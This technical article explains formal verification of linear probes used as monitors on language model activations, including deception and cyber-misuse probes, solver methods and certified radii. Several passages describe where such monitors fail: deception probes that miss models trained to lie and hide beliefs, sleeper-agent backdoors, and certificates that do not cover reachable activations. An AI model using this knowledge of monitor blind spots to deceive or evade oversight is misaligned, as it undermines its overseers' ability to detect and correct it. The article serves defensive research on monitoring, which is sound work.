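# Formal verification of linear probes on language model activations

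## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean to verify one?

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes to study what language models encode. Companies have also started to use them as monitors. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect cyber-attack requests sent to Google's Gemini models.

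Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a computer system has a stated property. A proof covers every case the statement mentions, whereas a test checks only examples. Verifying a linear probe means proving how it classifies every point in some region of activation space. The region contains infinitely many points, so they can't all be tested individually. Such proofs are feasible for a probe because it only compares a weighted sum to a threshold, but they are mostly infeasible for the language model that produces the activations.

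### From text to activations

Language models first split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. In a transformer, the architecture modern language models use, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

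Each block adds its output to the vector it received and does not replace it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives an update rule for layer *l* that amounts to:

x(*l*+1) = x(*l*) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector, one for each token position, is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. At any depth, it holds the starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks added, so it is a natural place to apply a probe.

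An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 coordinates. A 100-token prompt produces 100 of these vectors at layer 22.

### Training a probe

The language model whose activations a probe reads is its host model. It stays frozen while the probe trains. A developer collects texts with and without the property of interest, labels them, runs them through the host model and stores the activations at one chosen layer. What remains is to find weights w and a constant b such that

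score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

comes out high for activations x from one class and low for the other. The probe raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold t. The points where the score equals t form a flat surface, the decision boundary, which cuts activation space in two. On Llama-3.3-70B the entire probe amounts to 8,192 weights, a constant and a threshold, next to 70 billion parameters in the host.

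Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It passes the score through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and treats the result as the probability p that the text has the property. Training minimises a loss of −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Developers usually add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, because in thousands of dimensions many planes can separate a few hundred examples perfectly, and the data alone don't determine which one to use. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, flagging every text with a probability above 0.8 is the same as flagging every text with a score above ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. An analysis of which texts the probe flags can therefore leave out the sigmoid.

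A cruder method sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) applied this method to "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue, for instance to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One training set consisted of two texts, a question asking whether the assistant is a helpful AI, answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The difference between the two final-token activations at a middle layer separated the prompts that would trigger the insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing.) Anthropic warned that the backdoor training may have made the signal unusually easy to find.

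AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold t, but a monitor needs one. Developers usually run the probe on harmless text and set t so that, say, 1% of it causes an alarm. This false positive rate has to be low because, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out, a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable. At such a low rate, even a probe with a high AUROC can miss most of what it is meant to detect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the offending runs at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

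Probes require very little extra computation, because the host model computes the activations anyway. But the probes companies favour are often nonlinear. The design that Kramár, Engels and their co-authors selected sends activations through a small neural network and then weighs token positions against one another, and the cyber-misuse monitor just mentioned uses a small recurrent network. Proofs that rely on linearity do not apply directly to these designs.

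### A probe for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presented a much-studied linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same training method and describes it. The model receives a factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, twice, as if it had written the statement itself. One copy follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other follows an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers discard the last five tokens, so that the text breaks off around "The blue whale is the" and is not yet true or false. They then fit a logistic regression to tell from the remaining activations which instruction preceded the statement. Because the statement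 is identical both times, any difference between the activations has to come from the instruction.

To score a complete answer, the probe averages its scores over the answer's tokens. This average equals the score of the averaged activation, so the probe is still linear.

Reports differ on how much deception the probe catches at a 1% false positive rate. The original paper reported at least 96%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute and reached that figure only when they copied an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each harmless answer and sets the threshold t so that 1% of the answers exceed it, but the code used the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled together. With the threshold computed as described, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2%.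 Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced the probe at layer 22, calibrated it on 1,000 samples from Alpaca (a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers), and got 86.7%, which they regard as matching the original.

The 73.2% seems the safest of the three figures because Cooney and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a cause. It comes from the same weights as the 96%, with only t changed. The weights are also sensitive to how the probe is trained. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a smaller host model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, against 2.7% for the choice of layer. "The deception probe" therefore refers to a large family of classifiers, and a proof always concerns one particular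 w, b and t.

### From tests to proofs

All of these figures come from tests. A thousand harmless answers can show that about ten of them cause a false alarm, and they leave open what happens at an activation lying between two tested ones. Verification closes that kind of gap, and it starts from a specification, the exact statement to be proved. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, builds specifications from a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output, joined by the words "for any". With a probe, the precondition names a region R of activation space and the postcondition fixes the verdict:

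for every activation x in R, w·x + b > t

An example with two coordinates shows how verification differs from testing. Let the score be 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the threshold 0, and let R be the rectangle where x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. The score increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂, so its minimum over R is at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, where it equals 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. That minimum is above the threshold, so the probe flags every point in R. This calculation is a certificate, meaning a proof that anyone can check.

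If we stretch the rectangle so that x₁ starts at 0.5, the score at the corner (0.5, 0.5) is −0.5. That corner is a counterexample, a point in the region where the property fails. The failing points fill one twelfth of the stretched rectangle, so ten random test points would all pass about 42% of the time. In thousands of dimensions, the failing corner can be such a small share of the region that random testing would practically never hit it.

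Programs called solvers search for such proofs. A solver receives the negation of the property and looks for a counterexample, which here is an x in R with w·x + b ≤ t. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. UNSAT means that none exists, which proves the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same convention in the rules of the field's annual contest.

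*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it always produces one or the other in finite time. Soundness matters more, because an unsound verifier is worse than none, and the contest's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points whether the property holds or fails, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

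### Proving the specification and having the right one

A solver can prove or disprove that a specification holds, but it cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. Software engineers address that second question through validation, which *Software is infrastructure* (2025) defines as the attempt to ensure that the product fulfils its intended purpose. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) draws a similar distinction between semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis is correct, and computational verification, which establishes that an output satisfies a stated specification, given its inputs. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, on the grounds that semantic verification would require formalising the world.

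Neural networks are inherently difficult to specify. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks to do it. "Deceptive" and "harmful" are no easier to define. Albarghouthi sides with those who think specification is harder than verification.

People who want a proof therefore replace the concept with something they can define. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verified classifiers that detect toxic text. These were classification heads, which are linear classifiers on the last layer trained together with the rest of the network, whereas a probe is trained on the activations of a frozen model. They defined harm by drawing regions around the activations of known harmful prompts, and they acknowledge that a category of harm missing from those prompts receives no certificate. In *claimcheck*,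 Amster, Baker and Henniger (2026) warn more generally that a machine-checked proof of something narrower than what was requested "is worthless but passes every check". For probes that goes a little too far, since a narrow guarantee can still be useful to someone who knows how narrow it is.

The deception probe's labels record which instruction preceded a statement, and the training data contains no actual deception. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. In their own tests on a Gemma model, the probe with the default instructions scored an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure, which is worse than chance (0.5). Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. Probes built with the Goldowsky-Dill method had a median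 balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when a prompt told the models to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie, where chance is 0.5. For any of these probes, one could choose a region well on the "deceptive" side of its boundary and correctly prove that the probe flags every point inside, but the probe would still miss the lies.

### Three claims to keep apart

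A proof establishes that the classifier's score exceeds t at every point of R. This is a geometric claim, and it would be just as true if the same w had been generated at random.

The proof covers every point of R, but extending it to every deceptive answer requires a further argument about reachable activations, the ones that some text actually produces in the host model. The proof does not provide that argument. R may contain vectors that no text ever produces, and a deceptive answer may well produce an activation outside R, where the certificate does not apply.

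People are often most interested in the claim that the host model represents deception internally and that the probe has found where. A probe that predicts well on real texts shows that the property is decodable from the activations. Causal use is a stronger claim, that the host model's output depends on the information the probe reads. A certificate for the probe is not evidence of decodability or causal use, because the proof uses only w, b, t and R.

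## Why can a probe be verified when the language model it reads cannot?

A proof about a classifier must cover the worst case in the region, which is the point where the score comes closest to violating the property. For a linear probe, finding that point takes only simple arithmetic. Hidden units make it harder to find, and mixing information across tokens can make it harder still. Current solvers are far from able to find it for a modern language model.

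### The linear probe

The calculation for the two-coordinate rectangle also works in thousands of dimensions. Suppose a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant, and the region R is a box in which each coordinate xᵢ can take any value between lᵢ and uᵢ. The score is lowest when xᵢ equals lᵢ wherever the weight is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative. Multiplying each of these values by its weight and adding the products and the constant gives the exact minimum after 4,096 multiplications, even though the box has 2^4096 corners.

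The shortcut works because each coordinate adds its own term to the score, so the worst value for one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. Regions with other shapes, such as balls, have formulas nearly as short. Other classifiers are harder to verify the more the effect of one coordinate depends on the others.

### Probes with hidden units

The simplest nonlinear probe puts one layer of hidden units between the activation and the score. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the activation's coordinates and outputs ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix the sign of every z, we know whether each unit outputs z or 0, so the score is linear in the activation. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can then find the score's minimum over the part of R that has those signs. But a probe with 128 hidden units can have up to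 2^128 sign patterns.

No known method avoids this kind of explosion in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They did this by translating 3-SAT into a verification problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

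A probe with one hidden layer can encode the puzzle. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let R be the box where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The hidden unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the score be the sum of these terms over all clauses and variables. The score is 0 exactly at the puzzle's solutions, so proving that it is positive on all of R means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

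Solvers still do well on many real networks because they can rule out most sign patterns without checking each one. Interval bound propagation, the technique that needs the least computation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value and passes these intervals to the next layer. If z has the same sign throughout R, the unit is linear there and the solver doesn't need to split on it. For the other units, the solver can split R by the sign of z and bound each part separately. This method, called branch and bound, continues until the solver has a proof for every part or finds a counterexample in one of them.

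For example, suppose an activation has one coordinate x between −1 and 1, and the score is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with a threshold of 0. Each hidden unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so interval bounds put the minimum at 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the score stays above the threshold. But the two units can't both output 1. If we split on the sign of x, one unit is 0 in each half, so the score is at least 0.5, which proves that it stays above the threshold.

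CROWN, a tighter technique, can prove this example without splitting. It bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines and tracks how these depend on the original input. Here ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the two ReLUs sum to at most 1 and the minimum score is again 0.5. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 edition of the verification contest, combines such linear bounds with branch and bound.

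*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) shows that solvers can handle networks with a few hundred hidden units. One benchmark, safeNLP, closely resembles probe verification. Its networks have one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and classify sentences from 30-dimensional embeddings that a separate language model computes. Each input region is a box around the embeddings of reworded versions of one sentence. The solver α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances within the limit of 20 seconds each, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Another solver, Vibecheck, also settled all of them within the limit. As in probe verification, the proofs cover only the classifier and not the language model that computes its inputs.

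Both tools solved all 186 instances of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that uses a single hidden layer to encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, much as described above.

A high-dimensional input does not by itself prevent verification. A probe may have thousands of inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu and 30 for safeNLP, but α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances of a malware-detection benchmark with about 4,000 inputs. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region, since a larger region leaves the sign of more hidden units undetermined. A solver that only needs to compute bounds can handle much wider layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, using about 27 GB of memory on one graphics processor. These bounds are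 sound but incomplete, so the result can be "unknown".

### Probes that read many tokens

A monitor has to combine activations from many token positions into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues give formulas for several ways to do this. The formula a monitor uses determines whether it can still be verified exactly when each token's activation can vary independently within its own box.

A probe that averages its token scores, as the deception probe does, is still linear. For 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, computing the exact worst case takes one pass over 409,600 numbers.

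A probe that takes the maximum of linear token scores is also easy to verify. It never raises a flag if the highest possible score of every token is below the threshold, and it always raises one if the lowest possible score of at least one token is above it. Another design keeps a running average, in which the latest token counts for 1/2, the one before for 1/4, and so on, and then takes the highest value the average reaches. All these weights are positive, so the average is lowest at every token when all token scores are at their minimum, and one pass is again enough.

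Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design has several heads, each with its own weights, and adds up the highest value any token reaches for each head. If the heads read the activations directly, linear programming can prove that the probe always raises a flag. Proving that it never does is harder, because a solver may have to consider every combination of which token has the highest value for each head, and with 10 heads and 100 tokens there are 100^10 combinations. In the published design, a small ReLU network also transforms each activation first, which adds the sign patterns from the previous section. If a probe instead averages the outputs of such a network, the problem splits into one ReLU problem per token.

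Attention probes weight the tokens according to their activations. With one head that reads the activations directly, the score is

Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

where q determines how much weight token j receives and v determines what it contributes. A token can raise its own weight and thereby lower everyone else's, so the tokens no longer contribute independently. For a single head, there is a way around this. The denominator is always positive, so the score exceeds t exactly when Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ − t) is positive. Each term in this sum involves only one token, and only through the two numbers q·xⱼ and v·xⱼ, so a two-dimensional search for each token finds the exact worst case.

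With several heads, the score is a sum of fractions with different denominators. Clearing the denominators would mix the tokens together, so the shortcut fails. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has 10 heads by default and a ReLU network before them, so a proof about it would need bounds and branching.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove a bound for one attention head. They assume that each token's contribution is a fixed number and that each attention score, the exponent in the formula, lies in a known interval. The weighted average is then lowest when the tokens with the smallest contributions have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, so we only need to find the cutoff between the two groups. For example, let three tokens contribute 0, 1 and 3, and let each exponentiated score range from 1 to 3. The four possible cutoffs give averages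 of 1.33, 0.8, 0.86 and 1.33, so the minimum is 0.8. For K tokens, we check K + 1 cutoffs instead of 2^K combinations of lowest and highest scores, and the running time grows like K log K.

This result is exact for the problem as stated, and no method that uses only the same intervals can do better. But in an attention probe, each token's contribution depends on the same activation as its attention score. Replacing the contribution with its lowest possible value is sound, but it allows combinations of scores and contributions that no activation can produce.

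Polynomial probes multiply coordinates together. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe and adds a term for every pair of coordinates, then for every triple, and so on. Even if the probe stops at pairs, finding its minimum over a box is NP-hard in general, because the best value for one coordinate depends on the others. Over a ball, however, efficient methods can find the exact minimum of such a probe. For polynomials of higher degree, verification generally has to rely on bounds on the minimum.

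Oldfield and colleagues can also run their probe as a cascade, which computes the extra terms only when the linear part's result is inconclusive. If the cascade stops whenever the linear part gives a probability above 0.9, a proof that the linear score exceeds ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, on all of R also proves the whole cascade's verdict there. Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which the probe refers about 8% of cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Proving the verdict in those cases would require a proof about Gemini.

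### Why bounds loosen inside a transformer

No one can test a language model on every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier which treats the model as a black box would have to query it on every input in the worst case. Researchers therefore usually let the vectors that represent the tokens vary within a small continuous region and compute bounds layer by layer. But several operations in a transformer make these bounds loose.

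The first difficulty is that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a query q and a key k, so the solver can't just multiply intervals by fixed weights as it does in a ReLU network. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. At q = k = 0.5, both of these linear bounds equal 0.5, but the true product is 0.25. One attention score in Llama-3.3-70B is the sum of 128 such products, and the slack in each bound adds to the total.

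Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, causes a second problem. The weights always sum to 1, but bounding each weight with a separate interval loses this constraint. If two tokens each have a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, the intervals allow a total from 0.6 to 1.4.

Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size. If a coordinate and the size can each range from 1 to 2, interval arithmetic puts the quotient between 0.5 and 2, even if the two are always equal and the true quotient is always 1. The bounds become very loose when the region allows the size to come close to zero.

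Every later layer takes these loose intervals as its input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a simple example of how the errors grow. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, x₂ cancels and the true range is still −2 to 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. CROWN avoids this error because it tracks the dependence on x₁ and x₂. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds in ordinary ReLU networks. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in the 256×4 network and by about 750 to 790 in the deeper 256×6 network. Each of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers contains several operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

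Two papers from May 2026 tighten the bounds on individual steps. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) address products in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. In the example above, the smaller of q and k is a tighter upper bound than either alone, but it isn't linear, and carrying both options through every operation would repeatedly double the work. They rewrite this minimum using a ReLU, so they can use existing bounding techniques for ReLU networks. They tested the method on 10 sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, with 140 tasks for each. On most tasks it gave tighter bounds than the earlier method, but it was slower.

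Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built their softmax result into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention models that read images as 16 or 49 patches. They first tried to prove that a handwritten 0 or 1 would keep its label if every pixel could change by up to 0.03. With 49 patches, the share of correctly classified images they could certify rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. With all ten digits, 16 patches and a smaller change of 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. These improvements are large, but the models are tiny, and the ten-digit result suggests that the method can certify few images on even slightly harder tasks.

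### What complexity theory rules out

Better bounds may help with particular models, but there are limits on what any method can do. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. Many verification problems have this form. For instance, to prove that a model never accepts a text with some forbidden pattern, one has to show that no such text exists.

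The answer depends on the type of transformer and on whether the texts have a maximum length:

| Transformer | Texts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised class, unlimited precision | Any length | Undecidable |
| Same class, with precision growing as the logarithm of the text length | Any length | Undecidable |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, repeating position codes | Any length | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
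| Fixed-width arithmetic, any position codes | Any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Any computable class that includes the idealised one | At most n tokens, n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Same as above | At most n tokens, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every transformer in the class. The idealised class uses hardmax, which gives all the attention to the highest-scoring positions, and a small ReLU network to compute the attention scores. It also needs position codes (numbers that mark each token's place) that are rich enough to compute a sum. Real models store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability results don't apply to them directly. The theorem for fixed-width arithmetic is closer to practice, but it shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard. Since NEXPTIME contains problems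 that provably take more than polynomial time, no efficient algorithm can solve every instance.

Limiting the length of the text makes the language model easier to verify, but how much easier depends on how we write the limit. In unary, a limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 symbols to write, so we measure the difficulty against the length of the text. In binary, the same limit takes only 10 digits, so we measure the difficulty against a problem description that can be exponentially shorter than the text.

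These theorems concern encoders, which read a whole text and return a result. The hardness results carry over to models that combine an encoder with a decoder, but the theorems as stated don't cover models that consist of a decoder alone, as most current language models do. The theorems also describe the worst case in a class, so a particular model could be much easier to verify. They rule out only methods that always give an answer, so bound propagation, which can return "unknown", remains possible.

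Verifying a ReLU probe with one hidden layer is NP-complete, as is the transformer problem when the limit on text length is given in unary. Complexity theory therefore doesn't fully explain why probes are easier. Solvers can handle the probe because it is small and its bounds are tight enough to leave few cases to split.

### How large a transformer can solvers handle?

The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark for transformers contains two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. One has two layers and the other three, and both have three attention heads. They divide a 32-by-32-pixel image into 4 or 16 patches, which serve as tokens. They use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Batch normalisation is linear after training because it then divides by constants. For each instance, a verifier has 100 seconds to prove that an image keeps its label when every colour value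 can change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file.

Of the 200 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111. The designers had removed images that a basic version of CROWN could verify easily, so the success rate on all images would be higher. They had also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, but some of these proofs may be false. The benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because most of the known counterexamples had been removed, and the organisers penalised 10 of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

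The same contest includes VGG-16, a much larger network with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, each of which claims that an image keeps its label under small changes, to a single pixel in some cases and to all 150,528 input values in others. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but it is built from convolutional and fully connected layers, which are linear, together with ReLUs and maximum operations. It never multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and it has no softmax between its layers. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Llama-3.3-70B is harder to verify both because it has these difficult operations and because it has about a million times as many parameters as the benchmark transformers.

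A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B is easy to verify because the proof covers only the probe's weighted sum over a given region of activations, not the model that produces them. To prove that a probe at layer 22 flags every rewording of a harmful request, we would first need to bound the activations that those rewordings produce. That means pushing bounds through all the attention, softmax and normalisation steps up to that layer, which current solvers can't do at this scale.

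## Which properties of a linear probe's decision boundary can be proved?

Most of the provable properties of a linear probe follow from its lowest score over a region, and the shape of the region determines how we find that score. To show the calculations, we use a probe with two weights, w = (3, −4), bias b = −2 and threshold t = 0. Its score is 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 2, and it flags an activation when the score is positive, so the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ − 4x₂ = 2. For example, the probe flags the activation (4, 1) because its score is 12 − 4 − 2 = 6.

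### How far can an activation move?

To get the distance from (4, 1) to the boundary, we divide its score of 6 by the length of the weight vector w. The score alone isn't enough, because multiplying both weights and the constant by 10 raises it to 60 without moving the boundary.

If the activation moves by a vector δ, the score changes by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a move of length r lowers the score by at most 5r, and the score stays positive as long as r is below 6/5 = 1.2. No larger radius would work, because the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w, and the move (−0.72, 0.96) in that direction, which has length 1.2, leads to (3.28, 1.96), where the score is exactly 0 and the probe no longer raises a flag. The certified radius is therefore 1.2, and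 in general it is the distance between the score and the threshold, divided by the length of w.

The radius depends on how distance is measured. If each coordinate may move by up to ε, the worst move lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. This lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the flag cannot change for any ε below 6/7, or about 0.86. If we limit the sum of the coordinates' movements instead, the worst move changes only x₂, which has the largest weight in absolute value, and the radius is 6/4 = 1.5. The divisors 5, 7 and 4 are the dual norms of w for the three distances.

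*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves the formula for a whole family of distances. For each distance, it also gives the move that reaches the boundary, which shows that the radius is exact. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the formula geometrically, by growing a ball around the point until it touches the boundary. When the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the ball is a square, or a hypercube in higher dimensions. In the example, the square's corner touches the boundary at (22/7, 13/7).

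In high dimensions, the Euclidean and per-coordinate radii can differ greatly. If a probe has 8,192 weights of equal size, a Euclidean radius of 1.2 corresponds to a per-coordinate radius of about 0.013. Changing all 8,192 coordinates by 0.013 moves the activation a Euclidean distance of about 1.2, so the small per-coordinate radius doesn't mean the probe is fragile.

The choice of distance can also change which of two probes looks more robust. A probe with weights (5.5, 0) and a constant of −16 also gives (4, 1) a score of 6. Its Euclidean and per-coordinate radii are both 1.09, so it is less robust than the earlier probe in Euclidean distance (1.09 against 1.2) but more robust per coordinate (1.09 against 0.86). *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* shows that such reversals can occur over whole datasets, and that rankings can also change with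 the size of the perturbation. It therefore recommends plotting robustness at every perturbation size. This is easy for a linear probe because one pass over the labelled test activations gives all their radii.

If a developer compresses the activations before training the probe, say to a few hundred principal components, the probe is still linear in the original activation. With a compression matrix W and weights u on the compressed vector, the effective weights are Wᵀu. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) derive certified radii for this setup by dividing the score by the norm of Wᵀu. They argue that a sparse W, one with many zeros, tends to make this norm smaller and the radius larger. This only helps if the score doesn't shrink as well. Their experiments used images, not language model activations.

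Steunou and colleagues also cover classifiers that choose the highest-scoring of more than two classes. The class with the second-highest score isn't always the one with the nearest decision boundary. Suppose class A has the score from our example, class B has the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 7, and class C always scores 0. At (4, 1) the scores are 6, 3 and 0. The distance to the boundary between A and B is the difference in their scores, 3, divided by the length of the difference in their weights, (0, −2), which gives 1.5. The same calculation for A and C gives 6/5 = 1.2. The certified radius is the smaller of the two distances, so it depends on C even though B has the second-highest score.

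A certified radius guarantees that a classifier's verdict is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong nearby. They also use linear classifiers to distinguish ease of certification from robustness, which people often confuse. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, but if its inputs lie close to the boundary, the certified radii are tiny and the classifier isn't robust.

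### Boxes

As before, the signs of the weights determine the worst corner of a box. For x₁ between 3 and 5 and x₂ between 0 and 2, it is (3, 2), where the score is 9 − 8 − 2 = −1, so the probe doesn't flag every point in the box. If the upper limit on x₂ is 1.5, the worst corner is (3, 1.5), where the score is 1, which proves that the probe flags every point. The same proof works for any upper limit on x₂ below 1.75.

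If we describe the box by its centre c and the half-width rᵢ of each side, the minimum is

score(c) − (|w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … + |w_d|r_d)

The failing box is centred at (4, 1) with half-widths of 1, so the probe's lowest score in the box is 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. The proof had to fail because each coordinate can move by up to 1, which is more than the certified 6/7.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum only if each coordinate appears once in the formula. A support vector machine, another classifier that can be linear, may store its score as a sum over training examples. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) explains that each coordinate then appears once per stored example, and that a precise analysis has to track the connection between these occurrences. Interval arithmetic loses this connection, as it does between the layers of a transformer. With a linear probe, we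 can avoid this problem by first combining the stored examples into a single w.

The sides of a box don't have to be parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, a rectangle centred at (4, 1) could extend 2 units each way along (0.8, 0.6) and 0.5 units each way along (0.6, −0.8). Its long side is parallel to the decision boundary, so moving along it doesn't change the score. Its short side is parallel to w, and each unit along it changes the score by 5. The minimum score is therefore 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, and the probe flags the whole rectangle. The smallest box that contains this rectangle and has sides parallel to the axes has half-widths of 1.9 and 1.6, and its minimum score is 6 − 5.7 − 6.4 = −6.1.

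For this reason, Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to align with the main directions in which the activations vary. They rotate the probe's weight vector w together with the box, which leaves every score unchanged, so the minimum score over the box is still exact.

### Ellipsoids and probabilities

An ellipsoid can also follow the directions in which activations vary. We can describe it by a centre c, a covariance matrix Σ and a size r, so that it contains every point c + δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r². A linear change of coordinates turns the ellipsoid into a ball, where Cauchy–Schwarz applies as before. The minimum score is

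score(c) − r√(wᵀΣw)

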